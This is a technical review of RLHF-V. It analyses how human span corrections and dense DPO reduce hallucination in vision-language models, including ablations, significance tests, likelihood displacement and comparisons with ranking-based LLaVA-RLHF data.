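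The evidence on helpfulness is mixed. Informativeness on MMHal-Bench, as scored by GPT-4, rose from 33.4 to 40.0. On LLaVA Bench, where GPT-4 compares answers with a reference, the conversation score rose from 89.3 to 93.1, but detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and complex reasoning from 97.7 to 91.6. Yu and colleagues call these results comparable to the base model's. The fall in detailed description matters most, because a less detailed description makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

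In one of the paper's own examples, the models were asked to describe a photograph in detail. RLHF-V wrote two sentences about a black dog watching another dog on television, while LLaVA-RLHF added two people, two remote controls, a chair and a bowl. RLHF-V's answer is clearly better, but it is short for a detailed description. *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) reports RLHF-V's coverage on AMBER as 46.1%, a little below the 49.4% that Wang and colleagues measured for Qwen-VL and far below GPT-4V's 67.1%. Without a coverage figure for the original Muffin, it is hard to say how much of this gap the training caused.

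### How much the corrections contributed

Yu and colleagues' ablations let us separate the effect of the corrections from that of the VQAv2 fine-tuning. All figures in the table below are shares of responses in which human judges found an error. The first four columns come from MHumanEval and the last from the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench.

| Model | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any error | MMHal-Bench |
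|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% | 74.7% | 68.8% |
| Muffin with VQAv2 fine-tuning only | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 65.1% | 58.3% |
| RLHF-V | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| RLHF-V with image cropping | 18.5% | 13.7% | 14.4% | 59.6% | 54.2% |

Fine-tuning on VQAv2 lowered the overall rate by 9.6 points, from 109 responses with an error out of 146 to 95. Training on the corrections lowered it by another 9.6 points, to 81 responses. Half of the improvement therefore came before the model was trained on any corrections. The corrections cut the fine-tuned model's overall rate by about 15%, while the whole recipe cut the original model's rate by 26%.

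Most of the improvement on numbers came from VQAv2, perhaps because it includes many counting questions. All of the improvement on objects and positions came from the corrections. With 146 responses, a change of 14 is close to what chance could produce, so the even split is only approximate. The fall in object errors, from 50 responses to 32, is less likely to be due to chance.

Subtracting the MMHal-Bench errors from the MHumanEval total gives a rough idea of where each step helped, assuming the same judgements went into both scores. On the 96 questions, responses with an error fell from 66 to 56 after the VQAv2 step and to 50 after the corrections. On the 50 long descriptions, they fell from 43 to 39 and then to 31. The corrections seem to matter more for long text, which they were meant to improve, though about six in ten long descriptions still had at least one error.

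The paper gives no such breakdown for its largest result, the fall on Object HalBench from 50.5% to 12.2%. Fu and colleagues provide an indirect clue. They trained the VQAv2-tuned Muffin that Yu and colleagues had released on about 5,000 corrections. Their method, CHiP, cut the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench by 71.2%, and its rate was 52.7% lower than that of ordinary DPO. These percentages imply that ordinary DPO cut the rate by about 39%.

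If RLHF-V's corrections had a similar effect, the fine-tuned model must have been at around 20% before them, and most of the fall from 50.5% had already happened. This is a rough estimate across two different training runs, and it fits poorly with the human judges' finding that VQAv2 made no difference to object errors. Still, it is a good reason not to credit the 1,400 corrections with the whole drop from 50.5% to 12.2%.

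The evidence on cropping is weaker than the paper suggests. The overall hallucination rate was 59.6% with cropping and 55.5% without it, a difference of six responses, and object errors were less common with cropping. Accuracy on VQAv2, a much larger test, fell from 80.0% to 77.1%, so cropping did harm the model's ability to answer questions. Replacing dense DPO with ordinary DPO raised the overall hallucination rate by only two points.

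### Other models and a failed shortcut

Yu and colleagues then applied the same data and approach to LLaVA. The number of hallucinations fell by a relative 13.8%, and the share of responses with a hallucination fell by a relative 5.9%. That share had been 80.8% on MHumanEval, so the cut brings it to about 76%, or seven fewer responses out of 146. The full method had cut Muffin's rate by more than four times as much.

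A likely reason is that the annotators corrected Muffin's responses. Their corrections replace words that Muffin tends to write, and LLaVA may make different mistakes in different phrases. The team seems to have seen the need for corrections to other models' text, because within two weeks of posting the paper it released 1,065 more for LLaVA-13B's output.

Yu and colleagues also applied RLHF-V training to a stronger model, OmniLMM-12B. On Object HalBench, 4.5% of its object mentions were false, compared with 7.5% for RLHF-V and 7.3% for GPT-4V. They present this as evidence that the method works on stronger models, but they give no rate for OmniLMM-12B before the training, and a stronger model would have made fewer errors to begin with.

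RLHF-V also tried to do without annotators by fine-tuning its model on image descriptions from GPT-4V. This made hallucination worse. The model learned to mention more objects, as GPT-4V does, but it couldn't see them as well, so it guessed.

Corrections partly avoid this problem because they start from the model's own description. An annotator who changes "cat" to "cake" is relabeling an object in the window that the model had already detected but misidentified. A description by GPT-4V might also mention the lettering on the shop sign and the pattern on the cake stand. The experiment doesn't show that AI feedback can't work, since imitating a stronger model's descriptions is very different from using that model to find and fix errors.

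### Growth and reuse of the dataset

According to the project's code repository, *Towards Trustworthy MLLMs via Behavior Alignment from Fine-grained Correctional Human Feedback* (2023), the team released the LLaVA-13B corrections in December 2023. In January 2024 it released a larger set of about 5,700 corrected responses, the latest size listed. This set covers more models, including Qwen-VL-Chat and InstructBLIP, and adds paintings, landmarks and images containing text to the original everyday scenes. The licence allows only non-commercial use.

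"The RLHF-V dataset" refers to different data in different papers. The original results used about 1,400 responses from Muffin. Most later experiments used four times as many responses, from a mixture of models, so their results can't show what the original 1,400 would have achieved.

The developers of MiniCPM-V 2.0, a small model for phones and other devices, used the RLHF-V data in 2024. Fu and colleagues trained both Muffin and LLaVA-1.6 on it. Their method adds several terms to DPO, including one that gives changed spans more weight and another that teaches the model to prefer the real image to a noisy copy. On LLaVA-1.6, the share of Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucinated object was 55.5% lower than with ordinary DPO on the same pairs.

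The most informative reuse is by Amirloo and colleagues, because they compared datasets under equal conditions. They trained LLaVA 1.6-7B with ordinary DPO on 5,000 examples from each of three datasets and scored the results on the version of MMHal-Bench in which the judge sees the image. They also measured general helpfulness on LLaVA Bench and coverage of COCO objects, which they call recall.

| Training data | MMHal-Bench with image | LLaVA Bench | Object recall |
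|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1% |
| RLHF-V | 3.35 | 72.1 | 64.7% |
| VLFeedback | 3.00 | 83.1 | 68.0% |
| POVID | 2.93 | 81.9 | 71.8% |

The human corrections gave the best hallucination score by a clear margin. They also made the model less helpful and noticeably lowered its recall; none of the other data did either. Part of the improvement probably came from responses that described less. The corrected responses also came mostly from models weaker than LLaVA 1.6, so training may have pulled it towards their plainer descriptions. Muffin might not have had the same loss from training on corrections to its own text.

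A second experiment suggests that the corrected text caused the loss of detail. Amirloo and colleagues kept the images and prompts from the full RLHF-V dataset but discarded the responses. LLaVA 1.6-7B wrote new answers during training, and LLaVA 1.6-34B chose between them. Compared with training on the human corrections, the hallucination score was almost the same (3.27 against 3.26), while helpfulness rose from 70.6 to 79.7 and recall from 64.3% to 68.1%. For this model, an AI judge choosing between fresh answers reduced hallucination about as much as the annotators' rewrites, without the loss of detail.

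This does not undermine the original result, because no AI judge of that quality was openly available when Yu and colleagues collected their data. But in their next project, RLAIF-V, released in May 2024, they replaced the human corrections with feedback from open-source models. According to the *Model Card for RLAIF-V*, the 12-billion-parameter version started from OmniLMM, the model family that RLHF-V's human corrections had helped to train.

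## How RLHF-V's loss weights the corrected tokens

Yu and colleagues wanted the rewritten words to count for more than the rest of a response, because those words reflect the annotator's judgement about the image. Their method, Dense DPO, keeps the DPO loss and changes only the score that goes into it. In their test it did slightly better than ordinary DPO, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The algebra suggests that the difference was small because correction pairs already focus ordinary DPO on the edited text.

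### The dense DPO score

Let $y_u$ be the unchanged tokens of a response and $y_c$ the corrected ones. In the annotator's version the corrected tokens are the replacements, and in the original they are the wrong words. Yu and colleagues score each response as

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma\,|y_c|$$

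RLHF-V sets $\gamma = 5$, so a corrected token counts five times as much as an unchanged one. The reference model's score has the same form, so the log-ratio of a response is a weighted average of its tokens' log-ratios, which replaces $\rho(y)$ in the DPO loss. With $\gamma = 1$ it would be a plain average, and with a very large $\gamma$ only the edits would matter. All corrections get the same $\gamma$, whereas HSA-DPO, a later method, varies the weight with the severity of the error.

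If a response has 20 tokens and 3 of them are corrected, $N$ is $17 + 5 \times 3 = 32$, and the corrected tokens' share of the weight rises from 15% (3 of 20) to 47% (15 of 32). The shares are almost the same for the bakery description, which has 4 of 26 words changed.

The table below shows invented log-ratios for such a pair partway through training. Ten of the unchanged tokens come before the first edit and seven come after the last.

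| Part of the response | Tokens | Total log-ratio, corrected response | Total log-ratio, original response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 10 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Edited words | 3 | +1.5 | −3.0 |
| After the edit | 7 | −0.7 | −1.4 |

Ordinary DPO adds up each column, which gives −0.2 for the corrected response and −5.4 for the original. The margin is 5.2, and with $\beta = 0.5$ the loss is 0.07. Dense DPO multiplies the middle row by five and divides the totals by 32, which gives scores of 0.18 and −0.54. The margin is then 0.73 and the loss is 0.53, a little below the 0.69 at which training starts.

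The edited words account for 87% of the margin under ordinary DPO and 97% under dense DPO. This increase is much smaller than the one from 15% to 47% because most of the weight ordinary DPO gives to unchanged tokens doesn't affect the margin.

### What ordinary DPO already cancels

As in the bakery example, the loss terms for the text before the first edit cancel exactly, so ordinary DPO gives no gradient on the ten opening tokens in the table. The terms for the shared words after the edit cancel only partly, so training can move those words' probabilities apart in the two responses.

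The weighting therefore matters most when an error comes early in a long response. If the 2.65 corrections in RLHF-V's average 64-word response were evenly spaced, the first would come a little over a quarter of the way in. Roughly the first 17 words would have no effect on ordinary DPO's loss, but the unchanged words among the other 47 would still contribute to it alongside the edits. When the only error is in the last few words, ordinary DPO and RLHF-V's loss concentrate on nearly the same text.

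### What dividing by N does

Yu and colleagues divide each score by $N$ to stop longer responses from getting higher scores. Because this shrinks every score, it is equivalent to lowering $\beta$. For the pair in the table, dense DPO with $\beta = 0.5$ is the same as the weighted loss without the division and with $\beta = 0.5/32$, or about 0.016. Corrected tokens get five times the weight, but their effective $\beta$ is still only 0.078.

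A lower $\beta$ lets the model move further before the push fades. Suppose training changes only the six edited words, and all by the same factor. To bring the loss down to 0.31, ordinary DPO has to make each replacement 1.4 times as likely and each wrong word 1.4 times less likely. Under dense DPO the factor is 8.4. A replacement that starts at 30% can't become 8.4 times as likely, so the wrong words would have to fall even further. Common optimisers rescale the updates, so a smaller push doesn't necessarily slow learning, but the push does last longer. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a consistent result in text-only models, where weaker constraints led to large probability changes in a larger share of tokens.

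Because $N$ grows with the length of the response, the same error also counts for less in a longer response. In a 200-token description with 3 corrected tokens, $N$ is 212, and each corrected token has less than a sixth of the weight it had in the 20-token response. Ordinary DPO doesn't dilute edits this way, and the dilution is odd in a method meant to improve long descriptions.

Division by $N$ can also undo the exact cancellation before the first edit. Suppose the annotator replaces three wrong tokens with five. $N$ is then 42 for the corrected response and still 32 for the original. If $S$ is the total log-ratio of the shared opening, its contribution to the margin is

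$$\frac{S}{42} - \frac{S}{32} \approx -0.0074\,S$$

The sign is negative, so training makes the shared opening less likely. Each of its tokens gets a push about a quarter as strong as that on an unchanged token later in the original response. If the annotator had deleted the three wrong tokens without replacing them, $N$ would be 17 for the corrected response, and training would make the opening more likely. The direction depends on whether the correction is longer than the error, not on whether the opening is true. In the larger release of the RLHF-V data, the corrected response was longer in about two-thirds of the training pairs. A higher $\gamma$ enlarges the effect because each extra edited token adds $\gamma$ to $N$, here five instead of one. These pushes are small, and their effect on the finished model is unknown.

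### Dense DPO against ordinary DPO

Yu and colleagues also trained a model on the same corrections with ordinary DPO. The table gives the number of responses in which human judges found an error, out of 146 on MHumanEval and 96 on MMHal-Bench.

| Errors | Dense DPO | Ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Any type | 81 (55.5%) | 84 (57.5%) |
| Objects | 32 (21.9%) | 32 (21.9%) |
| Positions | 11 (7.5%) | 17 (11.6%) |
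| Numbers | 21 (14.4%) | 17 (11.6%) |
| Any type, MMHal-Bench | 50 (52.1%) | 52 (54.2%) |

The difference is three responses in total, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence of dense DPO's advantage. Dense DPO did better on positions and worse on numbers, and the two models made object errors equally often. Both scored 80.0% on VQAv2.

If the same judgements went into both benchmarks, two of the three responses come from the MMHal-Bench questions, most of which call for short answers. Of the 50 long descriptions, where the weighting should help most, 31 contained an error with dense DPO and 32 with ordinary DPO.

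With 146 items and a rate of 55.5%, the standard error of a single score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.555 \times 0.445}{146}} \approx 0.041$$

or 4.1 percentage points. If the two models had answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would be 5.8 points, and a difference would have to exceed 11 points to pass the usual 5% threshold.

Both models answered the same questions, which makes the difference between their scores less noisy, because some questions are hard for both. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of language models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single score. On a test of 164 programming problems, for example, a difference has to reach about 8 points to be statistically significant, instead of the 11 needed without pairing. By this rule, the two-point gap on MHumanEval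 is half a standard error, so dense DPO could be anywhere from about six points worse than ordinary DPO to ten points better.

The conclusion doesn't depend on Wang's rule. The case for dense DPO would be strongest if the two models differed on only three responses, all in its favour. Even then, chance alone would make all three favour the same model one time in four.

MHumanEval would need roughly 2,300 items for a two-point difference to reach the threshold. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting question-level differences between models and sampling several answers to each question, which would reduce the number of items needed. Training several times with each loss would also help, because a single run can't show how much the result varies between runs.

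The dense and ordinary DPO runs also differ in more than their token weights. Yu and colleagues give $\beta = 0.5$ for dense DPO but don't say what value they used for ordinary DPO or whether they divided its scores by length. If they used the same $\beta$ and summed the log-probabilities as usual, the two runs had very different effective values of $\beta$. A cleaner test would keep dividing the scores by length and set $\gamma$ to 1.

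So the experiment doesn't establish a benefit from the weights, and it is too small to rule one out. It gives better evidence about the corrections, because both forms of DPO left fewer responses with an error than the VQAv2 fine-tuning alone: 14 fewer with dense DPO and 11 fewer with ordinary DPO.

### When the corrected response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. It can fall because the corrected response became more likely, or because both responses became less likely, the rejected one more so. In the invented example, ordinary DPO's loss had dropped to 0.07 even though the corrected response was 18% less likely than before training.

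*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and defines it as a drop in the loss during which the average log-probability of the chosen responses also falls below its value at the start of training. The paper calls the displacement benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. For the bakery window, moving some probability from "cake" to "pastry" would be benign, but moving it to "plant" would create a new hallucination.

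Their simplest experiment trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, on a single prompt to prefer the one-word reply "No" to "Never" in response to a statement. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. The model scores each word by comparing its internal state with a vector for that word. Training moves the state along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". When the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

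The effect can be large in ordinary use. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals.

Some decline in log-ratios is unavoidable. For text sampled from the reference model, the average log-ratio equals minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the reference model and the trained one, so it is negative whenever the two models differ. *From r to Q* therefore identifies the choice of reference model as one cause of declining rewards. Correction pairs are close to text sampled from the reference model, because a model generated the original response and the corrected one is mostly the same text.

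### Why near-identical pairs are at risk

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace displacement to the gradients of the two responses. Let $g_w$ be the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make the chosen response more likely, and $g_l$ the same for the rejected response. After one small step of DPO, the log-probability of the chosen response changes by approximately

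$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

where $C$ is a positive number. The more text the responses share, the more the two directions overlap and the larger $g_w \cdot g_l$ becomes. If it exceeds $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$, the chosen response becomes less likely.

They also worked out how training changes each token's probability when two responses differ in a single word. Tokens before the edit keep the same probability, the replacement becomes more likely, and the shared tokens after the edit become less likely. The longer the shared ending, the more probability the chosen response loses.

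The shared ending loses probability because of how language models turn scores into probabilities. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its score is $1 - p$, so raising the score has a bigger effect when the token is less likely. Suppose "wall" has a probability of 60% after "One bicycle leans against the" and 50% after "Two bicycles lean against the". The corrected response pushes the score of "wall" up by 0.4, and the original pushes it down by 0.5. If the contexts are so similar that the model responds to both pushes in the same way, the net effect is −0.1, and "wall" becomes less likely in both.

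This result requires the shared words to be at least as likely after the correct text as after the wrong text, an assumption Yuan and colleagues take from earlier work. The assumption may often fail for hallucinations. The model wrote "sits in the window" after "a cat", and "sits" may well be more likely after "cat" than after "cake". If its probability were 50% after "cat" and 30% after "cake", the push down would be 0.5 and the push up 0.7, so "sits" would become more likely. The theory therefore doesn't establish whether the later text in a correction pair becomes more or less likely.

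In a test with GPT-2 small, Yuan and colleagues used pairs of answers that differed only in the word "positive" or "negative". The correct answer became more likely when it consisted of that word alone. It became less likely when a shared ending followed the word, and the drop was larger with a long ending than with a short one. The gradients of the contrasting words pointed in opposing directions, while those of the shared words were closely aligned. But the overall gradient condition predicted no drop in the cases with a shared ending. Yuan and colleagues attributed this to their approximation, so the condition is a rough guide.

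How much close similarity matters in real data is disputed. Yuan and colleagues report that Pal and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, saw chosen responses lose probability when the two responses in each pair differed by only a few edits. Razin and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, a large text-only preference dataset, and the number of edits did not predict displacement. A measure based on the model's internal vectors did. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the vectors the model computes along the chosen and rejected responses, the measure is

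$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2 = H_w \cdot (H_l - H_w)$$

Higher scores went with larger falls in the probability of the chosen response. For a correction pair, the vectors before the first edit are the same in both sums, so only the later text contributes to the difference. Razin and colleagues also found that these vectors almost always point in broadly similar directions, so the score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer. In the RLHF-V data the corrected response is usually longer, so by this measure span corrections may be less prone to displacement than their similarity suggests. But few pairs in UltraFeedback can be as similar as an original and its correction, so the finding may not carry over to span corrections.

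It is harder to predict where the lost probability goes. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyses a toy model that ignores word order, in which DPO moves probability to text made only of the words that best distinguish the chosen response. For the bakery window, that text would be "cake cake cake". *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that probability in a 410-million-parameter language model concentrated on outputs the model was already confident in. That would be worse for a vision-language model, because its confident guesses include objects it associates with a scene.

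### Whether the weights ease or worsen displacement

If displacement comes from the shared words after an edit, dense DPO should reduce it. It weights the replacement five times as heavily as the later text, so the gain on the edit is more likely to outweigh any loss elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues go further and propose a loss that compares only the significant tokens. Their version has to learn which tokens those are, whereas RLHF-V's annotators had already marked them.

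The one-word experiments suggest the opposite, because the contrast between the two words caused the damage there, without any later text. Extra weight on the corrected tokens makes that contrast count for more in training. More than a third of RLHF-V's corrections concern positions or numbers, where the wrong and right words are often closely related, such as "left" and "right" or "two" and "one". Training the model to prefer "one" over "two" might also raise the probability of "three", though nobody has shown this for image descriptions.

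Dividing by $N$ adds risks because it makes the shared opening less likely whenever the correction is longer than the error and keeps the push going for longer. In the worked example, the push fell to 14% of its initial strength under ordinary DPO but only to 82% under dense DPO. Dividing by length does not fix displacement either. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to summarise posts with two length-normalised losses, SimPO and IPO, the average log-probability of the chosen summaries still fell.

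The weights probably keep the corrected response from losing probability on the text it shares with the original, at some risk of lowering the probability around the edited words. Yu and colleagues report error rates but not the log-probabilities of the corrected responses during training, so their results can't confirm this. Tracking the log-probabilities of edited and unchanged tokens separately under both loss functions would test it with little extra work and no new annotation.

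### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to penalise the model when the chosen response falls below its starting probability. In the notation used here, the loss that Pal and colleagues proposed, DPO-Positive, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)] - \lambda \max(0, -\rho(y_w))\big)$$

When the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model, the extra penalty term is zero and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. In the worked example, $\rho(y_w)$ is −0.2, so with $\lambda = 5$ the penalty is 1 and the loss rises from 0.07 to 0.18. In the summarisation experiments, the chosen summaries became more likely under this loss and under three others that directly reward the chosen text.

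Several multimodal methods instead add an anchoring term, $-\log \sigma(\beta \rho(y_w) - \delta)$, which *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses with $\delta = 0$. Unlike the penalty in DPO-Positive, this term keeps pushing the chosen response's probability up after it has passed its starting value.

With span corrections, both remedies can reinforce errors that the annotator missed. These errors appear in both the original and corrected responses, so they mostly cancel in ordinary DPO, but a term that supports the whole corrected response supports them too. DPO-Positive limits this effect because its added term drops to zero once the policy makes the corrected response at least as likely as the reference model does, while an anchoring term keeps rewarding the missed errors.

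Razin and colleagues got better results by filtering the data. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores on a length-adjusted version of their measure raised the refusal rate more than adding ordinary training on the chosen responses did. They recommend collecting pairs with clearly distinct responses, which is the opposite of what span correction does. Filtering RLHF-V's 1,400 pairs the same way would also leave only about 70.

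Other work changes how DPO treats the rejected response or its distance from the reference model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) takes the second route, replacing the Kullback-Leibler divergence with other measures. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, take the first and test it on vision-language models. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - \alpha\, r(y_l)\big), \qquad r(y) = \beta \rho(y)$$

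The factor $\alpha$ stays near 1 until the gap between the two rewards reaches a target of 0.1 for each token in the two responses, and then shrinks. For two 20-token responses, the target is 4. If the chosen response has a reward of 3 and the rejected one −2, the gap is 5 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, which halves the weight on the rejected response and leaves the chosen response at full weight.

Huang and colleagues trained two InternVL3 models on about 320,000 preference pairs. With ordinary DPO, the reward for chosen responses rose at first and then declined to about +2, while the reward for rejected responses fell to −25. With ACPO, the two rewards settled near +10 and −20. On POPE, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 88.5 before training, 86.9 after ordinary DPO and 89.2 after ACPO.

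They blame the drop under DPO on displacement, but a reward of +2 means the chosen responses were still more likely than under the reference model, which isn't displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition. The scores don't track the chosen reward closely either. IPO barely changed the rewards, yet the larger model's POPE score rose slightly and the 8-billion-parameter model's fell from 88.8 to 85.6. Their pairs also differ from span corrections, because for image descriptions GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones with the image degraded or missing.

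## Corrections against whole-response rankings

The main argument for span corrections is that an annotator who rewrites the errors in an answer should teach the model more than one who picks the better of two answers. Yu and colleagues tested this by training the same model on each kind of feedback, and about 200 corrections did as well as 2,200 comparisons. But most of the other differences between the two datasets also favoured corrections, so the format alone probably accounts for only part of this 11-fold difference.

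### 200 corrections and 2,200 comparisons

The paper's abstract makes a looser comparison between RLHF-V, trained on 1,400 corrections, and the released LLaVA-RLHF model, trained on 10,000 comparisons. Human judges found an error in 72.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's responses on MHumanEval, 17.1 points more than for RLHF-V. But Muffin with only the VQAv2 fine-tuning and no corrections was already 7.5 points better than LLaVA-RLHF.

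Yu and colleagues compared the two kinds of data directly by training the same model on either their corrections or 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's comparisons "on hallucination", presumably the pairs that crowdworkers judged on hallucinations rather than helpfulness. As the amount of training data increased, the share of MHumanEval responses with an error and the number of hallucinated spans both fell faster with corrections. With 200 corrections, the share of responses with an error was comparable to that of the model trained on the ranking data.

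Based on the ablations described earlier, if both curves start from the fine-tuned Muffin, they start with errors in 95 of 146 responses, and the curve for corrections ends at 81. The two methods are therefore compared over a range of about 14 responses, and the level that 200 corrections and 2,200 comparisons both reached presumably lies somewhere within it.

On such a narrow scale, it is hard to estimate how much data of one kind matches a given amount of the other. If the rate fell steadily, every 100 corrections would lower it by 0.7 points, and the benchmark's standard error of about 4 points would correspond to about 600 corrections. The rate actually fell quickly at first, so the estimate of 200 corrections is less uncertain than that, but the ratio of 11 to 1 is still very rough.

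The ratio also depends on how well the comparisons worked. If 2,200 comparisons left the rate near its starting value of 65%, any dataset that helped a little would match them with very few items. A ratio of 11 to 1, or even 50 to 1, would then mostly reflect how little Muffin improved from this ranking data. The curves may also confound the amount of data with the amount of training, since with RLHF-V's settings 200 pairs give only about 44 updates, compared with about 300 for the full set.

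### Other differences between the datasets

| Difference | Corrections | Comparisons | Probably favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the responses | Muffin, the model in training | A fine-tuned LLaVA | Corrections |
| Prompts | Questions and requests for detailed descriptions | Last turn of a conversation about an image | Corrections |
| Chosen response | Rewritten to remove the errors | Better of two samples, possibly with errors | Corrections |
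| Annotators | Supervised by members of the research team | Crowdworkers paid per comparison | Corrections |
| Token weights | Five times the weight on edits | Almost every token differs, so little to emphasise | Corrections, slightly |
| Training settings | Those of the main RLHF-V model | Presumably the same | Corrections |
| Length within a pair | Nearly equal | Free to differ | Unclear |

The source of the responses may matter most, because the comparisons rank sentences that LLaVA wrote and Muffin might never produce. The opposite mismatch gives some idea of the size of this effect. Muffin's corrections cut LLaVA's rate by a relative 5.9%, compared with about 15% for the fine-tuned Muffin. If comparisons suffer a similar loss when they move between models, they could have been more than twice as effective on LLaVA as they were on Muffin. (OPA-DPO, a later method, starts from the idea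 that DPO learns poorly from text the model wouldn't have written itself.)

The prompts used to collect corrections were also closer to the test prompts. The annotators worked on responses to questions from Muffin's training data and to 16 requests written by GPT-4, such as to describe the key features of an image in great detail. About a third of MHumanEval consists of answers to similar requests, although no test prompt appears word for word in the training data. The comparisons, by contrast, come from conversations. In one of LLaVA-RLHF's worked examples, the user asks what a beginner should be careful about in conditions like those in a skiing photograph. Most of both answers is advice about equipment and technique, which has little to do with whether the model can recognize what the picture shows.

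The quality of the labels is harder to assess. Some disagreement is inherent in choosing between two long, partly wrong answers, and that is a fair criticism of whole-response rankings. But Sun and colleagues also gave their crowdworkers an example whose verdict contradicts its explanation. For an image of a cat resting on a couch, the explanation is that the first answer puts the paws in the wrong place while the second is factual, yet the verdict is that the first has fewer hallucinations. If the crowdworkers made similar mistakes, their labels were worse than a careful team's would have been.

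Corrections supply a better answer and also show where the errors are, which are separate advantages. RLHF-V's comparison can't separate them because it has no control in which annotators write a new description from scratch and pair it with the model's original. That control would supply a better answer without keeping the rest of the text the same.

Whole-response rankings could favor either shorter or longer answers. Shorter answers contain fewer errors, so crowdworkers who pick the answer with fewer hallucinations may often pick the shorter one. Training on those choices would make the model's answers shorter, which lowers the error rate on MHumanEval. However, LLaVA-RLHF's reward model learned to score longer answers higher when trained on the full set of comparisons.

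In a fairer test, the same annotators would correct some responses from the model being trained and compare others with a second sample. The team would then train on each kind of feedback with the same tuned loss. HSA-DPO, another later method, comes closer to this test with an ablation that uses coarser feedback.

### Efficiency per span, minute and dollar

The comparison of 200 with 2,200 counts annotated items, but correcting a response and ranking responses take different amounts of work. At RLHF-V's average of 2.65 corrected spans per response, 200 corrected responses contain about 530 corrections. Counting each correction as one judgement reduces the advantage from 11-fold to about 4-fold.

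The two papers don't report times that would show which method is faster overall. The 200 corrections take less time than the 2,200 comparisons if correcting a response takes less than 11 times as long as choosing between two. That seems likely for short answers. Each comparison involves reading two answers, so if the answers were as long as RLHF-V's, the comparisons would require reading 22 times as much text as the corrections. But correcting also requires checking every claim against the image and finding the right words. In the translation study by Kreutzer and colleagues, correcting took about five times as long as marking errors, and choosing the better of two answers may be quicker than marking.

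LLaVA-RLHF's comparisons cost 30 cents each, so 2,200 of them cost $660. For the same money, a team could pay up to $3.30 for each of 200 corrected responses. If the crowdworkers had to judge all 10,000 pairs to produce 2,200 verdicts on hallucination, the comparisons cost $3,000 and the limit rises to $15. Corrections could plausibly cost less than either limit, but this calculation relies on a rough and confounded equivalence between 200 corrected responses and 2,200 comparisons.

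### The released LLaVA-RLHF model

If LLaVA-RLHF's comparisons were unusually weak, they are not representative of ranking data in general. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) retested the released models in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* and listed them beneath LLaVA-1.5, a later and stronger version of LLaVA.

| Model | AMBER, responses with a hallucination | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination |
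|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| LLaVA-RLHF-7B | 46.6% | 53.2% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.8% | 51.9% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-RLHF-13B | 38.6% | 52.3% | 44.7% |

LLaVA-RLHF did not start from LLaVA-1.5, so this result doesn't show that training on comparisons made LLaVA hallucinate more. Sun and colleagues started from LLaVA-SFT+, which they had fine-tuned on about 220,000 examples, while LLaVA-1.5 had 665,000. Their 7-billion-parameter model also takes images at 256 pixels, compared with 336 for LLaVA-1.5. On AMBER, the gap is 11.9 points between the smaller models and 6.8 between the larger ones, which both use 336 pixels, so resolution may explain part of the difference.

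The same problem affects a comparison in *Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4V rated how faithful answers were to the image on a scale from 1 to 5, and LLaVA-RLHF-13B averaged 3.40 against 3.63 for LLaVA-1.5-13B. LLaVA-RLHF hallucinated at nearly the same rate as its true starting model on MMHal-Bench. Its score on LLaVA-Bench, which measures general helpfulness, rose from 86.3 to 94.1 for the smaller model and from 85.2 to 95.6 for the larger one. The training mainly improved helpfulness, which would make sense if crowdworkers had judged most of the 10,000 pairs on helpfulness.

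Yang and colleagues list hallucination rates on AMBER of 25.1% for RLHF-V, a figure they took from earlier work, and 38.6% for LLaVA-RLHF-13B. But RLHF-V covered 46.1% of the objects and LLaVA-RLHF covered 52.3%, so some of the gap probably comes from RLHF-V's less complete descriptions.

### The same comparisons under DPO

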